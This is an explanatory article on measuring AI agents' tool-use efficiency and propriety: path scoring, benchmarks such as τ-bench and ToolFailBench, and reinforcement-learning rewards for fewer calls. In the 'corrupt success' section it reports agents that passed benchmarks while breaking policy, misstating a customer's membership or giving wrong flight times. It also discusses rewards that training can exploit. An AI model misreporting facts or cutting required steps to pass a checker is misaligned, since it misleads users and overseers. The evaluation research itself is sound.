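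Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, matched the final human labels on 81.6% of the steps. The two models they examined in detail had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often mistook for helpful ones. Whether an exploratory search was worthwhile may become clear only several steps later, if the agent uses what it found. Model judges are therefore least reliable on the calls that most affect an efficiency score.

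Evidence graphs avoid that problem but take a lot of work. The researchers put the cost of TAE-Bench at about 12,000 dollars, including task design, graphs and model evaluation, or 63 dollars per task. Even if all of that money had gone to the 573 human solutions, each would have cost only 21 dollars, so the total probably leaves out much of the experts' time. Each graph also works for only one task. A benchmark can reuse it for every new model, but a company studying its agents' everyday work would need a new graph for almost every request.

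## Whether the path should be scored, and what happens when agents are trained on it

Anthropic advises developers to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Its engineers found that tests requiring specific tool calls in a set order are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches the designers did not expect. Call success rate, step efficiency and EIR all measure the path in some way, so this advice could be an argument against all three.

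But Anthropic's examples check parts of the path. A sample test for a customer-service agent requires the refund to appear in the database, and also requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100 dollars, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns. The advice is therefore best read as a warning against prescribing the whole sequence.

In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) say that how strictly to check an agent's path depends on the task. If a simple task has one best solution, a test can require a specific call. For example, an agent asked about today's weather has to search the web instead of answering from memory. For complex tasks, they recommend looser checks, such as asking a judge model whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely. They also keep end-to-end benchmarks, because an agent can pass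 every small test and still fail the whole task.

### Objections to scoring the path

Users mostly want the result, and a customer waiting for a refund doesn't care how many database queries it took. But a checker that inspects only the final state can miss other effects of the run. LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRefine*, point out that a failed attempt may already have changed an external system in ways that are hard to observe, and that calls can be rate-limited or paid. This is a good reason to check for side effects such as duplicate payments, but a weaker reason to penalise an agent for opening the same file twice.

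The variety of valid paths is a serious problem for any metric that compares a run with a known solution. AgentLens, for instance, gave low scores to 15 passing runs that took a valid approach missing from its reference. Metrics based only on whether calls worked, or on how many there were, are less affected.

Extra calls may also be prudent. The annotators in RideWay preferred the run with more calls in half of the pairs that differed only in calls, mainly because the additional calls checked something. This is evidence against treating every call above a reference as waste. A path check can also require extra calls. For example, Mullen and Gunderman suggest testing whether an agent that changed a build file runs the validator before it reports that the work is done.

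Tokens, money and time measure an agent's resource use more directly than the number of calls does. Kapoor and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that evaluations should control for cost and show it together with accuracy. They are right about cost, and in TAE-Bench even the number of rounds predicted token use better than the number of calls did. Counting failed and redundant calls is mainly useful for diagnosis. A developer can't tell from a high bill whether the agent guesses file paths or repeats its searches, and those problems need different fixes.

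### Checking calls without a reference path

Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, score the path without comparing it to a solution. They ask how far a run gets before its first invalid call, meaning one that uses an unavailable tool, breaks the schema, or depends on a state or value that doesn't exist. If the first invalid call in run $i$ is call number $f_i$, and the run has $T_i$ calls, its score is

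$$\frac{f_i-1}{T_i}$$

A run without invalid calls, such as Run A, scores 1. Run B scores only 0.1 because its second call used a wrong path. If the same mistake had come in call 9, the score would have been 0.8. The score also doesn't measure redundancy, so Run A would still score 1 if the agent opened the receipt five more times.

Rezaeian and colleagues tested agents on 200 tasks from each of two tool-use benchmarks, BFCL v3 and ToolSandbox. One agent wrote a plan and followed it without checking it first. With GPT-5.4 as the model, it succeeded on 94% of the BFCL tasks, but only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls, so at least half of its successful runs contained an invalid call. On ToolSandbox it had the highest success rate (69%), and 48% of its runs were free of invalid calls. When a second component checked the plan before the agent acted, the share of runs free of invalid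 calls rose to 94% on both benchmarks. Checking the plan takes additional model calls, which the score does not count.

These results can support either side. The agents worked in very different ways that their success rates didn't show, but most of the BFCL runs with an invalid call still succeeded. In a simulated environment, a rejected call does little harm. The case for counting such calls is stronger where each attempt costs money or changes something.

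### Economy and propriety

An agent can be economical and still break the rules. Economy concerns how many calls, tokens or minutes a run uses, while propriety concerns whether the agent followed policy, respected the user's wishes and told the truth. Suppose an agent handling the expense claim opens the claim and the receipt, guesses the policy limit correctly and calculates the right amount. It makes only three calls, fewer than Run A, and none of them fail, but it approves a payment without checking the policy. Run B checked the policy, although it used ten calls.

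Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measure the two separately. Their framework, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, has four axes:

- Utility is whether the agent completed the task.
- Efficiency covers turns, time, tokens and tool calls, along with a judge model's verdict on whether any calls were redundant or irrelevant.
- Interaction quality covers the user's effort, the length of the agent's messages, and whether the agent respected the user's wishes and answered every question.
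- Procedural integrity asks whether the agent's actions followed the policy, whether it described the policy correctly, whether it did what it said it had done, and whether it reported data accurately.

Cao and colleagues applied this to τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They tested three models and ran each task four times. GPT-4.1 played the customers, and GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own.

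They call a run a "corrupt success" if it passes the benchmark but fails at least one of six checks: the four for integrity and the two on the user's wishes and questions. Their gated success is a product, so a single failed check sets it to zero:

$$U' = U \cdot I_{pc}\, I_{pf}\, I_{ec}\, I_{df}\, I_{intent}\, I_{qf}$$

Here $U$ is 1 if the run passes the benchmark, and each $I$ is 1 if the run passes the corresponding check. The first four checks are for policy compliance, policy faithfulness, execution consistency and data faithfulness. The last two are for the user's wishes and questions.

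| Airline tasks | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per run | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Judged efficient | 94% | 76% | 89% |
| Actions followed policy | 84% | 77% | 36% |
| Reported data accurately | 99% | 91% | 45% |
| Success rate | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Success rate after the gate | 44% | 30% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. GPT-5 had the lowest share and Mistral the highest. On the shop tasks, Mistral succeeded more often than Kimi without the gate (68% compared with 61%) but less often with it (16% compared with 27%). The gate also lowered the share of shop tasks that GPT-5 completed in all four attempts, from 58% to 24%.

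Efficiency was a poor predictor of whether an agent followed policy. The judge found redundant or irrelevant calls less often in Mistral's airline runs than in Kimi's, but Mistral broke the airline's policy far more often. GPT-5 made the most calls of the three and still got the best efficiency rating, which fits the earlier evidence that the number of calls alone doesn't show whether any were wasted.

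In one corrupt success, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but still described the customer as a Gold member when it handed the case to a human colleague. The run passed because the benchmark only required the agent to look up the account and leave the database unchanged. In another, Kimi changed a booking correctly but told the customer that the 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. Counting failed or redundant calls would not have exposed either problem.

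#### How solid the corrupt successes are

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed 124 of them. This is good evidence that most of the flagged violations were real, but it doesn't show how many the judge missed. GPT-5 may have overlooked some of its own mistakes.

The gate also treats every violation as equally serious, so an unnecessary transfer to a human agent disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk. The policy checks also need a written policy, which many tasks don't have.

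Some of the flagged runs exposed faults in the benchmark. In one, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered the customer a new booking, which the policy allowed. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the booking. The run passed, but it would have failed if the agent had made the booking, because the checker penalised any change to the database. Reading the path therefore helps check the outcome test as well as the agent.

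### Agents that ignore what a tool returns

A tool call can return exactly what the task needs and still have no effect on the answer. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested this with 1,000 short tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 tasks the model needed a tool, and the tool returned a value chosen to differ from the one the model had probably memorised. An answer with the memorised value suggests that the model ignored the tool. The other 250 were controls that the model should answer directly, although the same tools were available.

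A rule-based program and two judge models labelled each response, and the majority label was used. The first three columns of results below cover tasks that needed a tool. They don't quite add up to 100% because some models also invented information the tool had not returned.

| Model | Used the result properly | Made no valid call | Ignored the result | Called a tool on a control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
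| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 98.4% |

GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen2.5-72B scored almost the same overall, but GPT-5.4-Mini ignored results more often and Qwen skipped the tool more often. Among tasks that needed a tool call, Llama-3.1-8B made a valid call in 79.4% and ignored the result in 30.4%, so it ignored about 38% of the results it received. Call success rate would count the calls with ignored results as successes.

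Most models rarely ignored tool results, but how often they did depended on the subject. Excluding the two Llama models, Soni found a median rate of 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity, using only the rule-based program. The finance tasks involved figures such as share prices, for which models have plausible values in memory.

ToolFailBench gives models higher scores for trusting their tools, which is right for results such as a current share price but not in every case. In PlanBench-XL, some tools returned impossible values, and an agent did better if it rejected them. An agent needs to accept sound results and reject faulty ones, so a low rate of ignored results is only good if the tools are reliable.

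### Combining success with economy

| Method | What an agent can give up for a better score |
|---|---|
| Separate columns | Nothing, since the reader decides how to weigh them |
| Plot of success against cost | Nothing, but several agents may remain without a winner |
| Success gate on each run | Success on some tasks, in return for economy on others |
| Weighted average | Success or economy, at a rate set by the weights and scales |

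Reporting success and cost in separate columns keeps all the information, but it doesn't show which agent is better when one succeeds more often and the other costs less. Plotting success against cost at least lets readers rule out any agent that another beats on both. A buyer can then set a minimum success rate and choose the cheapest agent that meets it.

Even with a success gate, which gives failed tasks a score of zero, averaging over tasks can rank an agent with a lower success rate higher. Suppose one agent solves 90% of tasks with an efficiency of 0.6, and another solves 60% with an efficiency of 1. Their averages are 0.54 and 0.60, so the second agent scores higher even though it fails four times as often.

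A weighted average is even more permissive, because poor work can still earn points for using few calls. This is how SPIRAL overtook ReAct in the overall MCP-Cosmos ranking. Anthropic's guidance describes both weighted scoring, where the combined score must reach a threshold, and binary scoring, where every grader must pass. Binary scoring suits rules that an agent must never break, but it would be too strict for limiting the number of calls, since one extra search could fail an otherwise good run.

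Products also have an exchange rate, although it is less obvious. Ye and colleagues summarise success rate $\text{SR}$ and average calls $\text{AC}$ in one number, the hypervolume:

$$\text{HV} = \text{SR}\left(1-\frac{\text{AC}}{T_{\max}}\right)$$

$T_{\max}$ is the limit on calls, set at 20. On one set of questions, an untrained model with 4 billion parameters answered 21.4% correctly with an average of 6.22 calls. After training to use fewer calls, it answered 15.6% correctly with an average of 1.11 calls. Both versions have a hypervolume of 0.147, so under this score the saved calls fully offset the loss of more than a quarter of the correct answers.

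Ye and colleagues calculated that, for one of their 9B agents with a limit of 20 calls, saving one call was worth about 2.4 percentage points of success rate. With a limit of 100 calls, the same formula gives about 0.4 points. They therefore base their main conclusions on success rate and number of calls separately.

### Training agents to make fewer calls

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at tasks with a reward and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, an extra search doesn't lower it and may raise it, so training can encourage unnecessary calls. Such a reward may also penalise a correct call because the final answer was wrong, as Ma, Yang and colleagues point out in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (2026).

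*OTC* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced OTC-PO, a training method that scales the reward for a correct answer so that using fewer calls earns more. It assumes that the optimal number of calls for a given question and model is the smallest number with which that model can answer correctly. A model that already knows a fact may need none. In tests with small models that could search the web or run code, OTC-PO reduced calls by up to 73.1% with comparable accuracy.

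According to Ye and colleagues, OTC-PO defines the optimal number of tool calls as the fewest the model used in any correct attempt at the same question. One lucky guess can therefore set the standard, as with any reference taken from the shortest successful run. If that guess used no calls, a careful attempt with two searches looks wasteful.

#### The collapse to zero calls

Ye and colleagues reimplemented OTC-PO and trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 with it. The 27B model almost stopped using tools after about 300 training steps, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt. A longer run of 1,000 steps ended the same way, and success on the training tasks fell too. The 4B and 9B models did not collapse.

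A model that has stopped calling tools is hard to train to call them again. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If none of the attempts calls a tool, there is no tool call to reinforce, even if a search would have led to a better answer.

This result comes from one model size in a reimplementation by researchers with a competing method. The 27B model also had a higher learning rate than the smaller ones, so a lower rate might have prevented the collapse. Still, the result shows that rewarding a model for correct answers with few calls doesn't guarantee that it keeps making the calls it needs.

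### How the CARE-PO reward works

CARE-PO, the method of Ye and colleagues, changes the reward to avoid this outcome. It works as follows:

1. Before training, a judge model reduces a known successful run of each task to its essential steps. The number of steps becomes the reference budget $B$, which stays fixed during training. The judge also lists the evidence that the agent has to find.
2. The method counts the calls in each attempt and charges exact repeats twice. The result is $S_{\text{charged}}$.
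3. It adds a charge for missing evidence. If $\text{Cov}$ is the share of the listed evidence that the attempt found, the cost is
$$u = \frac{S_{\text{charged}}}{B} + (1-\text{Cov})$$
4. It converts the cost into an efficiency factor between 0.5 and 1.5:
$$E = 1+0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big)$$
5. It multiplies this factor by 1 if the answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, it multiplies the factor by at most 0.3, depending on how much evidence the attempt found.

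A failed attempt can therefore earn at most 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, however few calls it makes, which is less than the minimum of 0.5 for a correct attempt.

The number $\gamma$ sets how steeply the reward falls as cost rises. During training, most prompts carry a tag for low or high effort. $\gamma$ is 1.5 for low effort, 1 without a tag and about 0.67 for high effort, so near the budget an extra call lowers the reward 2.25 times as much at low effort as at high effort. After training, the user can include a tag to choose low or high effort.

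For the expense task, suppose the budget is four calls and the evidence consists of the claim, the receipt and the policy. Run B's charged count is 12 if only the repeated receipt and the repeated claim count double. The published rule compares just the tool and its arguments, so it would also charge the retry after the timeout twice, for a total of 13. These are the rewards without an effort tag:

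| Attempt, all with the correct answer | Charged calls | Missing evidence | Cost $u$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 4 | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Run B, retry exempt | 12 | None | 3.00 | 0.52 |
| Run B, published rule | 13 | None | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Skips the policy and guesses the limit | 3 | One third | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Guesses the whole answer | 0 | All | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Skipping the policy saves a quarter of the budget, but the penalty for the missing evidence equals a third of the budget, so skipping it doesn't increase the reward. Ye and colleagues ensured this for every training task by requiring the budget to be at least the number of pieces of evidence. But a lucky guess without any calls still earns as much as Run A. The reward discourages guessing mainly because most guesses are wrong, and a wrong answer without evidence earns nothing.

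To further protect against collapse, CARE-PO adds the known successful run to each group of eight attempts. This run usually has more calls than necessary and scores below the group's average, in which case it has no direct effect on the model. If most attempts fail, however, it scores above the average, and training moves the model towards it.

### What the training achieved

Ye and colleagues trained each model on 300 tasks and tested it on 165 GAIA questions. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of calls.

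| Model | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.27 | 28.1%, 4.14 | 31.9%, 5.01 | 31.9%, 7.60 |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.26 | 40.6%, 5.01 | 39.8%, 3.42 | 43.8%, 4.44 |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.66 | 52.1%, 5.57 | 57.4%, 5.20 | 54.7%, 6.12 |

The 27B result for OTC-PO comes from a version saved before the collapse. On GAIA, five of the six CARE-PO settings had a higher success rate than the untrained model and used fewer calls. The sixth, the 9B model at low effort, used 58.6% fewer calls and processed 67% less context, with about the same success rate.

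Just asking the model to limit its calls worked much less well. When the prompt gave the untrained 9B model a call budget, its success rate fell to 35.4% and it made slightly more calls than it did without one.

Much of the saving came from runs that were going badly anyway. The share of the 9B model's runs that used up all 20 calls fell from 15.6% to 1.4% at low effort, which accounts for 58.5% of the reduction in calls. The judge model labeled 58% of the removed calls as repeats, 20% as bringing no new information, and 21% as necessary, so the training also removed some useful work.

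The loss appeared when Ye and colleagues tested the models on four further, easier question sets, in which most questions require combining two facts. The 9B model's success rate fell on all four sets at both effort levels. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and 70.4% at high effort. The 27B model showed no significant change, and the 4B model had no significant losses and some gains. OTC-PO had a similar problem at 4B, with success on 2WikiMultihopQA dropping from 66.0% to 52.0% as calls fell by half. These questions involve few redundant calls, so a model that has learned to make fewer calls starts to drop necessary ones.

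It is less clear which part of CARE-PO prevents the collapse. Removing the penalty for missing evidence hardly changed the 9B model's success rate, and calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00, entirely in runs with wrong answers. But the 9B model didn't collapse under OTC-PO either, so this experiment can't show whether the penalty keeps the 27B model using its tools.

All of these tasks were questions with a checkable answer. An agent that changes bookings or makes payments must also take steps that don't affect whether a checker accepts the result, such as verifying a customer's identity. A reward for fewer calls could teach it to skip them. CARE-PO could list these steps as required evidence, but Ye and colleagues have not tested it on such tasks.

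### Other ways to influence the number of calls

Rewarding tool use causes the opposite problem. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) examines models that can zoom in on parts of an image. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool made one model, Qwen2.5-VL, call it more often. This corrected more answers that the model would otherwise have got wrong, but also spoiled more that it would have got right. The bonus did not make the model much better at choosing when to call the tool.

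*ToolVision* (2026) uses a reward that penalises calls only above a threshold, so a few extra checks don't reduce it. Before this training, the researchers test which questions the model answers correctly only with tools, and the reward gives weight to tool use on those questions. But the paper's measure of successful tool use requires every call to return without an error, so a run like Run B would not qualify even though the agent recovered from both errors.

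Anthropic had the same balancing problem when it built tests for web search in its Claude app. Testing only questions that require a search can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. The team therefore included questions the model should answer from its own knowledge, but still needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right.

Developers can also change an agent's tools and leave its model unchanged. In *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools*, Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) looked for sequences of calls that agents often make in the same order and merged each into a single tool. For example, an agent that often looks up an employee and then fetches one of their documents could do both with one call. On two benchmarks, this reduced the agent's calls to its model by up to 11.9% and raised the success rate by up to 4.2 percentage points. The drop in calls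 isn't evidence about the agent's judgement, since the merged tool does the same work in fewer steps, but it is a real saving that doesn't require the agent to skip anything.
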